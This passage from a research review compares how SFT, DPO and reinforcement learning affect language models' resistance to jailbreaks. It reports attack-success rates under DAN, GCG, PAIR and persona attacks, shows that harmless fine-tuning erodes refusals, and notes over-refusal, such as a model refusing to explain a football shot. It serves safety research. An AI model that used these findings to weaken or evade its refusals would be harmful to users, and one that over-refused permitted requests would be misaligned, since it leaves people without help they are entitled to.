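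Lambert and colleagues changed the data but kept the objective when they repeated the SFT stage on the 8B model without the safety datasets. The safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed about the same. The safety data therefore added 18 points through imitation alone, about three times as many as the model later lost during DPO. Since they removed plain and adversarial prompts together, we can't tell how much each contributed. In a separate run, they left out 100,000 real chatbot conversations instead, and safety rose slightly, to 95.2.

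The average does not show where the losses after SFT occurred. The table below reverses the benchmark scores to show the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse, so lower is safer.

| Prompts not refused | 8B, SFT | 8B, DPO | 8B, final | 70B, SFT | 70B, DPO | 70B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain requests | 1.6% | 5.6% | 5.3% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| JailbreakTrigger | 4.2% | 13.0% | 14.5% | 4.7% | 13.0% | 13.3% |
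| DAN | 11.7% | 30.3% | 38.0% | 6.3% | 31.0% | 32.3% |

DPO lowered the 70B model's score by one point on plain requests and by 25 points on DAN. The number of DAN prompts, out of 300, that the 8B model failed to refuse rose from 35 to 91 after DPO, and then to 114 after reinforcement learning on maths and formatting constraints. Testing only plain requests would have revealed little of this. The 8B model's accuracy fell less on WildJailbreak's own test set, from 86.7% to 81.1% and then to 78.8%, perhaps because its SFT data included prompts of the same kind.

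These figures count a response as a failure whenever the classifier WildGuard did not label it a refusal, so some of the added failures may be vague or harmless answers. The models also seem to refuse less often in general after DPO. Accuracy on XSTest, where more than half the prompts are harmless, rose with DPO at both model sizes, which is consistent with fewer refusals of harmless prompts.

The most likely cause of the drop in safety is the preference data, which rewarded helpfulness and had no criterion for harm. Lambert and colleagues also chose the final mix for its average over all skills, so safety could drop as long as other scores rose enough. The 8B model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of everyday instructions, rose from 12.4% to 33.5% in the same stage. But they did not report a DPO run on pairs rated for harmlessness, which would be needed to rule out the DPO loss itself as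 the cause.

### OLMo 3 on harmful requests

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) ran the same audit on twelve OLMo 3 checkpoints. They used 436 requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Each model responded to each request once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer gave harmful help. The last column shows results from SORRY-Bench's own judge, which applies a different standard.

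| OLMo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench, unsafe | AILuminate, unsafe | SORRY-Bench's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct, SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think, SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |

SFT again produced nearly all of the safety improvement, and DPO made both branches less safe on every measure. In the Instruct branch, unsafe answers rose from 13 to 23 on SORRY-Bench, which would be weak evidence alone, but they rose by about 50 on AILuminate, or roughly four standard errors. Reinforcement learning had a less consistent effect. It made the Think branch safer on both benchmarks, but the Instruct branch's rate of unsafe answers fell on SORRY-Bench and rose slightly on AILuminate.

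The unsafe rate after SFT stays low even when the model doesn't always take its most likely next token. Latif and colleagues sampled the Instruct SFT model's responses at temperatures up to 1.0, and its unsafe rate stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% on SORRY-Bench and between 5.2% and 6.4% on AILuminate. They did not measure over-refusal on these checkpoints, so DPO may have removed some unnecessary refusals along with the necessary ones.

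The gap between the branches is weak evidence about the effect of their training objectives, because their data differed too. Part of the gap may also come from models writing out their reasoning at test time. In Qwen3 models, where reasoning can be switched on without changing the weights, doing so raised the unsafe rate by 2 to 9 points.

RL-Zero has no SFT stage, so it shows how reinforcement learning alone changes a pretrained model. The pretrained model's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 39.0%. After reinforcement learning, the rate ranged from 10.3% with training on instruction-following to 55.7% with training on general tasks. A low rate does not necessarily mean that the model learned to refuse, because off-topic and garbled answers also count as safe.

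It is unclear how much of this carries over to jailbreaks, because AILuminate and the SORRY-Bench requests used here are mostly plain harmful requests, and Latif and colleagues did not run their test of reworded requests on OLMo. On other models, that test showed that compliance with plain requests can be a poor guide to compliance with reworded ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct complied with 13.1% of the original SORRY-Bench requests, a lower rate than any of the three commercial models under the same judge, but with 91.5% under the most effective of 20 rewordings. In Tülu 3, DPO weakened refusals of both plain requests and jailbreaks, which suggests that it would also weaken OLMo 3's refusals of jailbreaks. The Tülu 3 results also suggest that the damage would be larger on jailbreaks than on plain requests, but for OLMo 3 that is a guess.

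### Adding DPO to small chat models

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) did use jailbreaks in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*. They tested 59 chat models of up to 5 billion parameters on 70 harmful questions, both stated plainly and under eleven jailbreak attacks. Their results include three models that developers had released both after SFT and after a further DPO stage. Each cell in the table gives the ASR before and after DPO. The SimpleAdaptive attack combines a long jailbreak template with an optimised suffix.

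| Model | Plain request | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG | SimpleAdaptive | Average of all 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2B | 18.6% → 45.7% | 36.0% → 54.3% | 12.9% → 50.0% | 65.7% → 80.0% | 41.7% → 60.5% |
| H2O-Danube-1.8B | 61.4% → 60.0% | 39.1% → 53.4% | 67.1% → 65.7% | 38.6% → 70.0% | 53.3% → 62.7% |
| H2O-Danube2-1.8B | 41.4% → 51.4% | 38.9% → 58.0% | 68.6% → 72.9% | 35.7% → 67.1% | 55.7% → 62.7% |

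The ASR was higher after DPO in 30 of the 36 comparisons, lower in four and unchanged in two. Wang, He and colleagues put the usual increase at 10 to 40 points. That is on the high side, because only half of the comparisons reach 10 points and the averages for the two Danube models rose by 9 and 7. With 70 questions, sampling alone could shift a single comparison by several points, but the overall increase is still hard to dismiss.

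The DPO models often began by refusing and then complied anyway. Wang, He and colleagues suggest that preference pairs chosen for general helpfulness, with too little safety content, weakened the refusals learned in SFT. That matches the likely explanation for Tülu 3, but they describe their analysis of causes as largely observational. The models also did not always refuse reliably before DPO, since the first Danube model already complied with 61% of plain harmful requests after SFT.

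These results are consistent with the experiments in which DPO sharply cut attack success rates. Guan and colleagues trained on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, while Tülu 3's pairs came from ratings of general quality. The same family of objectives strengthened refusals in Guan and colleagues' experiments but weakened them in Tülu 3, which is difficult to explain if preference optimisation protects models by itself.

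### How much identically trained models differ

All of these comparisons use one checkpoint per stage, but training results depend partly on chance, such as the random seed that sets the order of the training examples. Lambert and colleagues ran SFT on the 70B model with three seeds and kept the best run. The model's average score over all skills ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 across the three runs.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how chance affects jailbreak resistance. They started with 75 pretrained models of 1 billion parameters each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data recipes (ways of choosing and filtering the pretraining text). They gave every model the same SFT on the Tülu 3 mixture and the same DPO on OLMo 2's pairs, twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150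 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and WildGuard labelled the refusals.

A model's vulnerability to a prompt is the share of its responses that are not refusals, and averaging over the prompts gives its overall vulnerability. Chang and colleagues split the variance of that average across models into three parts:

| Source of the difference | Share of variance | 95% interval |
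|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

All 150 models had the same objectives and safety data, so neither can explain these differences. About half the variance comes from the pretraining text and half from chance, though the intervals are too wide to treat that split as precise.

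Two models with the same average can still fail on different prompts. To measure this, Chang and colleagues correlated the vulnerabilities of each pair of models across the prompts. With only 20 responses per prompt, noise would keep even two identical models from correlating perfectly, so they corrected for it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here $r$ is the observed correlation. The reliabilities $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ measure how consistently each model's own responses rank the prompts. They are estimated by comparing one half of each model's samples with the other. For example, if $r$ were 0.80 and both reliabilities were 0.95, the corrected correlation would be 0.84.

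| What two models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Two models built on the same pretraining run fail on almost the same jailbreaks. Repeating the pretraining on the same data lowers the correlation between their failures by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The pretraining data thus affects how often a model fails much more than which prompts it fails on. These effects can differ because the correlation ignores differences in overall failure rate.

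The similarity comes from sharing the pretraining run itself, not its seed. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice on their own hardware, using its original seed. Models from the original run and its repeats correlated at 0.844 on average, much closer to the figure for separate runs than to the 0.984 for models from a shared run. Runs with the same seed can diverge because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny differences accumulate over a long run.

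WildGuard misses many refusals of jailbreak prompts, which is a weak point. Its labels gave an average vulnerability of 52.8%, and an audit lowered that estimate to 27.8%. But the gap between shared and separate runs also appeared when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. The gap was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with WildGuard's labels for the same responses.

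Every model had also learned to refuse from Tülu 3's safety data, so the pattern might have been specific to that data. Chang and colleagues therefore took the three pretrained models of one recipe and repeated the SFT stage with the same amount of safety data from other public sources, leaving DPO unchanged. The gap between shared and separate runs was 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the same models with the original data. The similar gaps show only that the pretraining run still affects the final model with either dataset. The new data could have made all the models much safer, or much less safe, without changing the gap.

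### What chance means for comparisons of single checkpoints

A single model's average vulnerability typically differs by 3.4 points from the average for its data recipe. In 23.4% of cases, comparing two recipes using one model of each gave the opposite result to comparing them using all six models per recipe. Leaderboards of finished models have the same problem, and those models also differ in other ways.

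Experiments that compare SFT with DPO usually start both from the same pretrained model, which removes the variation from pretraining and leaves only the variation from post-training. If post-training accounts for 19/51 of the variance within a recipe, as the shares above imply, its standard deviation is about 2.1 points, and two models trained identically from the same starting point would typically differ by about 3 points. A gap of less than 6 points between one SFT model and one DPO model could then easily be due to chance. This is a rough estimate from small models with high failure rates, and the figure could be quite different for other models and tests. The two nearly identical DPO runs by Zbib and colleagues differed far more than this in over-refusal.

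By that standard, the 19- and 25-point losses on DAN in Tülu 3 are too large to be due to chance. DPO also starts from a specific SFT checkpoint, which should make chance differences between the stages even smaller. The smaller changes are less certain, including the effect of reinforcement learning on Tülu 3's average and on OLMo 3's Instruct branch.

Claims about particular attacks need more caution than claims about averages. Chang and colleagues ranked 91 jailbreak templates by how well they worked on each model. The best template stayed the best in 67% of model pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in 27% of pairs that shared just the data recipe. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed about a quarter of the time on a model from a separate run. So if DPO helps against one attack and not another in a single pretrained model, the pattern may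 not hold in a second model pretrained on the same text.

Every model in the study went through both SFT and DPO, so the results don't show whether DPO's effect varies between pretraining runs. Running more post-training seeds on one pretrained model wouldn't reveal such variation. Measuring it would require testing models from several pretraining runs before and after DPO.

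## Reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training data

An experimenter can use the same prompts and responses for SFT and DPO. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to the training prompts, and these change as training changes the model, so nobody can fully separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the data.

The gradients make the overlap explicit. For a single prompt $x$, and leaving out the KL penalty, the two methods push the parameters in these directions:

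$$\text{SFT: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \qquad\quad \text{RL: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Reinforcement learning samples responses from the current model $\pi_\theta$ and weights each one by its reward $r$, whereas SFT takes responses from a fixed dataset $D$ and weights them equally. Changing the reward changes the responses the model generates, and therefore its later training data.

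Researchers can still hold the prompts, the reward and the starting model fixed. If they also fixed the responses, the method would be closer to the reward-filtered fine-tuning that Meta used for much of Llama 2.

Training can reward a refusal only if the model produces one itself, so the outcome depends heavily on the starting model. If the model refuses a given jailbreak 1% of the time, eight independent samples will include at least one refusal about 8% of the time. If it refuses 10% of the time, they will include at least one about 57% of the time. The data from the earlier SFT stage therefore also affects what reinforcement learning can achieve.

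### What each method requires of its responses

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, worked out what preference pairs must contain for DPO to find the best model, and whether RLHF requires less. They call DPO offline because it trains on responses collected beforehand, and RLHF online because it keeps sampling new responses from the model during training. In their analysis, both methods start from the same pairs, whose responses come from the reference model.

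The DPO loss constrains only the responses in the pairs, and only relative to each other. In a hypothetical example, a harmful prompt has three possible responses: a refusal, a harmful answer in plain English and a harmful answer in code. The reference model never gives the coded answer, so the pairs compare only the refusal and the plain English answer.

| | Refusal | Plain harmful answer | Coded harmful answer | DPO loss ($\beta=1$) |
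|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.11 |
| Model B | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.11 |

Models A and B both make the refusal nine times as likely as the plain harmful answer, so they have the same loss, although B nearly always gives the coded harmful answer. RLHF would rule out B because it computes its KL penalty on the model's own responses. Those would include the coded answer, which the reference model never gives, so the penalty would be infinite.

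The formal condition for DPO is global coverage. There must be a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every possible model $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

The reference model must therefore give a reasonable probability to anything that any model might write. RLHF needs only local coverage, which sets the same kind of bound, with a constant $C_{\varepsilon}$, for models whose average KL divergence from the reference is at most $\varepsilon$. In the example, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is infinite because some model could give the coded answer. Any model with a finite KL divergence from the reference gives that answer zero probability, so its ratio never exceeds 2.

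Let $J$ be the RLHF objective computed with people's true reward, and $\pi^*$ the model that maximises it. Let $\delta$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. For DPO, the learned reward is the one implied by the model's probabilities. Song and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\delta}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\delta}\big) \ \text{ with } \varepsilon = \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

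where $R$ is the largest reward, positive or negative, that the reward model can give, and $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant multiple of". If global coverage fails, some model with an accurate implied reward on the reference model's responses has $J = -\infty$.

That last result concerns what DPO permits, and training might never produce such a model. There is some evidence, though, that training can move a model in that direction. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight responses. One response that was missing from the preference pairs rose in probability from 0.11 to 0.23 under DPO. PPO, with its KL penalty on sampled responses, kept such responses unlikely.

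It is less clear how much the theory favours RLHF in practice. A real language model gives every response some probability. If the coded answer has a probability of one in a million, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least a million. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the RLHF guarantee has to cover models with a KL divergence of up to 20. A model that always gives the coded answer is within that limit, with a divergence of 13.8 (the natural logarithm of a million), so $C_{\varepsilon}$ is also at least a million. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local constant can be very large, but assume that it is not.

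DPO can improve a model by moving probability to responses outside the pairs. Song and colleagues give an example in which the dataset lacks the best response, and DPO correctly makes that response more likely while making both responses in the data less likely. The shift was bad in Razin and colleagues' model, which moved from "No" towards "Yes". Whether the shift helps depends on how the model generalises from the pairs.

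Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid, HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss. The penalty is computed on the model's own responses, which need no preference labels. On summaries of forum posts, HyPO raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced its divergence from the reference model, from 69 to 49. HyPO can accurately be described either as a new objective or as DPO with extra data.

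All of this concerns coverage of responses. Both guarantees assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, so they don't apply to jailbreak prompts from outside that distribution.

### DPO and PPO on safety data

Xu, Fu and colleagues also compared the two algorithms on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. In each pair of responses, they marked the more helpful one as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned only on general instructions. They scored the results using models published with the dataset, and measured helpfulness relative to the dataset's own chat model.

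| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| Then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| SFT on safe responses, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on the model's own responses, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| DPO on the model's own responses, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
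| SFT on general instructions, then PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

With the same starting model and preference dataset, PPO's share of safe responses was 44 percentage points higher than DPO's. Most of that gap disappeared when Xu, Fu and colleagues changed DPO's starting model and its pairs. In some runs, the SFT model trained on safe responses wrote new answers, a learned reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. One round gave 86.7% safe responses, compared with 71.8% using the dataset's pairs, and further rounds matched PPO. PPO's safety advantage therefore seems to come largely from training on fresh responses scored by a reward model, which DPO can also do.

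PPO was still much more helpful than DPO on the model's own responses. Over-refusal could explain some of that difference, but Xu, Fu and colleagues did not measure it separately. The comparison also did not involve jailbreaks, so its safety rates are not attack success rates.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* covers more components of preference training but has the same limitation. Its safety score averages ToxiGen, a test of toxic text about social groups, and XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that look dangerous. Across all skills, the paper ranks the quality of the preference data as most important, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used in reinforcement learning.

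For safety, the choice of data matters much more than the choice of algorithm. The SFT model scored 91.8. After DPO on each of 14 preference datasets separately, the score ranged from 58.1 to 93.1. The two lowest scores came from training on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote between two models' answers and apparently often prefer the more toxic one.

PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety also comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena data. The model trained on it with PPO scored 79.4, and the one trained with DPO scored 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO ranged from 0.7 points worse than DPO to 0.6 points better. PPO seems to have limited the damage from bad preference data, perhaps because its penalty kept the model closer to the SFT model, but it offered no general safety advantage.

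The low rank of prompts is weak evidence about jailbreaks, because the experiment added prompts about mathematics and coding. Adversarial prompts might have had a much larger effect on safety.

### SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning against jailbreaks

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did test jailbreaks and compared all three kinds of training. Their method, TARS, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason about a request before answering it. They applied it to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

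Kim and colleagues began with a light round of SFT, in which the model imitated the larger model DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and answers on 1,000 harmful prompts. They then used 2,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The harmful ones came from WildJailbreak, from another safety dataset called Aegis, and from an automated search for prompts that defeated the SFT model. The search combined ten kinds of harm with twelve styles of attack, including role play, slang and misspellings. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary requests, and half only looked dangerous. They trained five versions of the model, with the share of harmful prompts ranging from 10% to 90%.

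For each prompt the model wrote eight responses. The reward for a response is

$$r = r_{\text{format}} \times \begin{cases} r_{\text{safe}} & \text{if the prompt is harmful} \\ r_{\text{help}} & \text{if the prompt is harmless} \end{cases} \qquad r_{\text{safe}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m < 0.1 \\ 1-m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response correctly separates its reasoning from its answer and 0 otherwise. A general reward model supplies $r_{\text{help}}$, which lies between 0 and 1. OpenAI's moderation tool rates the answer for several kinds of harm, and $m$ is the highest rating. An answer with $m = 0.05$ gets the full score, and one with $m = 0.4$ gets 0.6.

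A blank or irrelevant answer to a harmful prompt also earns the full reward. When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon reached its maximum, the responses got shorter, and the model refused to explain how to shoot a goal in football. Once a model refuses everything, all eight of its responses to a prompt earn the same reward, so comparing them gives no signal for changing the model. Adding harmless prompts with their own reward prevented this collapse.

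The comparison models started from the same lightly trained SFT model and used the same prompts:

| | SFT | DPO | TARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | Eight per prompt from DeepSeek-R1 | Eight per prompt, made into four pairs | Eight per prompt from the current model |
| Use of the reward | None | Ranks the responses | Weights the responses |
| Learning rate | $3\times10^{-4}$ | $3\times10^{-4}$ | $10^{-6}$ |

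The DPO loss included an SFT term on the chosen response. Kim and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning without reasoning, which required a separate SFT stage on answers alone.

Kim and colleagues attacked each model with GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and PAP on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Every attack except PAP adapted to the model under test. They also measured over-refusal on XSTest's harmless prompts.

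Averaged over the attacks, TARS had the best trade-off, resisting more attacks than the SFT and DPO models at a given rate of over-refusal. Raising the share of harmful prompts made the TARS models safer but more prone to refuse harmless requests, while it had little effect on the safety of the SFT and DPO models. Even reinforcement learning without reasoning had a better overall trade-off than SFT with reasoning, although SFT did better against GCG.

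The next table compares TARS and SFT models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. A response counts as complete if the model finished its reasoning and moved on to an answer.

| Attack | Complete responses, SFT | Complete responses, TARS | ASR among these, SFT | ASR among these, TARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 91.9% | 68.7% | 17.3% | 7.2% |
| PAIR | 94.8% | 99.9% | 27.0% | 5.6% |

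GCG disrupted the TARS model's format far more often than the SFT model's. Among incomplete responses, the attack succeeded 16.2% of the time against TARS and 21.1% against SFT. Across complete and incomplete responses together, it succeeded about 10% of the time against TARS and 18% against SFT.

GCG may also have been weaker against these models than it could have been. Kim and colleagues used it to search for text that makes the model begin its reasoning with a harmful answer, because attacking the final answer directly would have taken too much computation. The TARS model sometimes wrote that harmful opening but then ended its reasoning and gave a safe answer.

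### What the TARS comparison matched

SFT, DPO and TARS used the same prompts, including jailbreaks, so adversarial prompt coverage cannot explain why TARS resisted attacks better. This is one of the stronger results in favour of preference optimisation, but the responses and training settings also differed between the methods.

Kim and colleagues trained the SFT model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers without requiring those answers to be safe. To test whether bad examples were the problem, they sampled 16 responses per prompt, kept the eight with the highest reward and repeated the SFT run. They also tried using the harmful prompts from the initial SFT stage and training for twice as long. Neither change made SFT robust. The first check is useful because it gives SFT some of the reward's information, but it would not help on prompts where all 16 of DeepSeek-R1's answers were harmful.

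The learning rate is a bigger concern. The SFT and DPO comparisons used $3\times10^{-4}$, ten times the rate of the initial SFT stage. Kim and colleagues had chosen that lower rate because heavier training made the model's responses less varied, and they cite evidence that low rates help models generalise. Their extra SFT checks used $10^{-4}$ and $3\times10^{-4}$, so they never tried the lower rate in the comparison. They conclude that SFT's performance depended more on the learning rate than on the choice of examples or the amount of training. The same rate looks even higher for DPO, because Hu and colleagues found that a rate sixty times lower badly damaged a 3-billion-parameter model, although rates are hard to compare across training setups.

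Imitating another model may itself have weakened SFT. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports SFT runs on Qwen3-4B that differed in which model wrote the reasoning and answers. The average ASR was 11.4% when the model learned from its own responses and 26.2% when it learned from Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The self-trained model scored lower on general ability, though, at 63.7% against 69.0%. The objective was the same in these runs, yet their ASRs differed by 15 points, which is more than the 8-point gap between SFT and TARS under GCG.

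A fairer test would run SFT on the best of the model's own responses and tune the learning rate for each method. Some developers already train models repeatedly on data the models write themselves. In *STAR-S* (2026), a model reasons about safety rules and trains on that reasoning, and the improved model then writes the next round of data. When the model fails to refuse a harmful request, hints prompt it to reconsider, so it can learn from refusals that ordinary sampling might never produce.

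*Beyond SFT* (2025) argues for reinforcement learning on the grounds that SFT is unreliable. Safety gains from SFT varied between model families, and only one of the datasets it compared improved safety consistently across categories of harm. This may be a good practical reason to try reinforcement learning, and it is also further evidence that results depend on the data even when the objective stays the same.

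Kim and colleagues also compared TARS with Zou and colleagues' representation rerouting, after retraining the rerouted models without XSTest in the training text. The TARS model had a slightly better trade-off than a rerouted Llama-3-8B, despite being less than a fifth of its size. The rerouted Mistral model refused many harmless prompts, often by producing gibberish.

### Two stages with one judge

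OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trains its o-series reasoning models, which began with o1, on safety using SFT and then reinforcement learning. OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives this model a prompt and the relevant part of its safety policy, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. OpenAI filters the results using a reward model that has access to the policy. It removes the policy text from the prompts and uses the remaining examples for SFT, so the model learns to recall the policy without being given it. In the reinforcement learning stage, the same reward model scores new responses.

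The SFT stage here is already close to preference optimisation. A reward model selects the responses used for training, which come from a model of the same family, although the loss doesn't compare responses. Moving from SFT to reinforcement learning changes how the reward model's scores are used in training, but it also introduces new prompts and responses.

o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a combination of jailbreak resistance and over-refusal. Those models differ from o1 in almost every part of their training and, for the most part, in whether they reason before answering, so the result cannot tell us how much each stage contributed. OpenAI kept the two-stage design when it changed what the model should aim for. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), SFT teaches the model to choose between three kinds of response, where the earlier method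 had it either comply or refuse, and reinforcement learning refines that behaviour.

### Changing the reward on the same conversations

A later OpenAI study separates the reward from the prompts more cleanly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning twice on the same starting model, with the same amount of computation each time. One run used only OpenAI's standard data. The other replaced 5% of that data with synthetic conversations designed to test traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction, and rewarded responses that showed those traits.

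Jagadeesh and colleagues tested resistance to hostile prompts by telling each model to adopt a persona before it answered questions from five health and mental-health evaluations. Higher scores are better.

| Persona | Standard data | With 5% trait data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Gives bad medical advice | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Gives forbidden mental-health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
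| Gives careful medical advice | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The bad-advice persona lowered the standard model's score by 64% and the trait-trained model's by 26%. The careful persona raised both scores by about the same amount, so the trait-trained model had not stopped following persona instructions altogether.

The two runs differ in both prompts and reward, so Jagadeesh and colleagues added a third that used the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model with the trait reward improved on seven. The new conversations therefore did little without the new reward. Nobody tested the trait reward on standard prompts, so it might need suitable conversations to work.

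This is good evidence that the reward matters when the prompts stay the same, much as changing the preference labels matters for DPO. It isn't evidence that reinforcement learning works better than SFT, because every run used reinforcement learning. The third run was tested on ordinary evaluations but not on the hostile personas, so the link between the reward and resistance to those personas is an inference.

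The persona test is also narrower than a jailbreak benchmark. It used two hostile personas written in advance, with no attacker adapting to the model, and it measured the quality of answers instead of how often the model gave harmful help. The test also overlapped somewhat with the training data, since health was one of the twelve subjects in the trait data and some training conversations included adversarial framing.

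The trait-trained model refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard model. On the alignment evaluations, the rates were 23.9% and 13.2%. Refusals do not explain all of the improvement on those evaluations, because the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions that both models answered.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned a trait-trained model to give bad medical advice. Its scores on three alignment tests unrelated to health fell by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. The researchers point out that the smaller drop could therefore come from the trait reward or from extensive reinforcement learning of any kind.

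## Six objectives compared on harmless training data

Training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, as the summarisation run on Llama-2-7B-Chat showed. Businesses often train chat models further to adapt them to a task such as tutoring or legal work. An objective could be good at making a model robust but poor at keeping it robust through this later training, or the reverse. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer et al., 2026) studied how well robustness survives by training chat models on harmless tasks with six different objectives and then attacking them.

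### How harmless training weakens refusals

In an early demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) trained two chat models for one pass on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that got a seriously harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Both models had already been through RLHF, so preference optimisation did not stop this training from weakening their refusals.

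The damage can be much worse. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca examples and tested it on plain harmful requests. They also tested two versions that first received extra SFT on safety examples. Some runs changed all the model's weights, while others used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

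| Starting model | ASR before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| With 256 safety examples | 0.0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| With about 10,000 safety examples | 0.0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

The model with 256 extra safety examples was safer than the original before the harmless training but less safe after it, so a low ASR at the start does not guarantee a low one later. After the 100-example runs, ten safety examples were enough to bring the ASR back to 0%, which suggests that the harmless training had overridden the refusals without erasing what the model had learned about harm.

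Guo and colleagues added the extra safety through SFT alone, so we can't tell from their results whether refusals learned through DPO last longer. The DPO models that Guan and colleagues trained also lost some of their safety after training on harmless data, so DPO doesn't guarantee that refusals last.

### The six methods

Vennemeyer and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and repeated some runs on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their four datasets covered school mathematics problems (GSM8K), engineering questions from the exam benchmark SuperGPQA, legal reasoning and cybersecurity advice. Every run used LoRA with the same learning rate and stopped at a fixed token budget, from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) count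 about 520 tokens in an average GSM8K example, so these budgets correspond to roughly 50 to 1,500 examples of that length.

The six methods differ in their data as well as their losses:

| Method | Change to the training examples | Change to the SFT loss |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | None |
| Conditional fine-tuning | A control signal marks which kind of behaviour an example shows | None |
| Inoculation prompting | Half of the prompts also ask for bad behaviour | None |
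| KL-regularised fine-tuning | None | Adds a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model |
| DPO | Adds an unsafe rejected response | Replaces it with a comparison |
| ORPO | Adds an unsafe rejected response | Adds a comparison |

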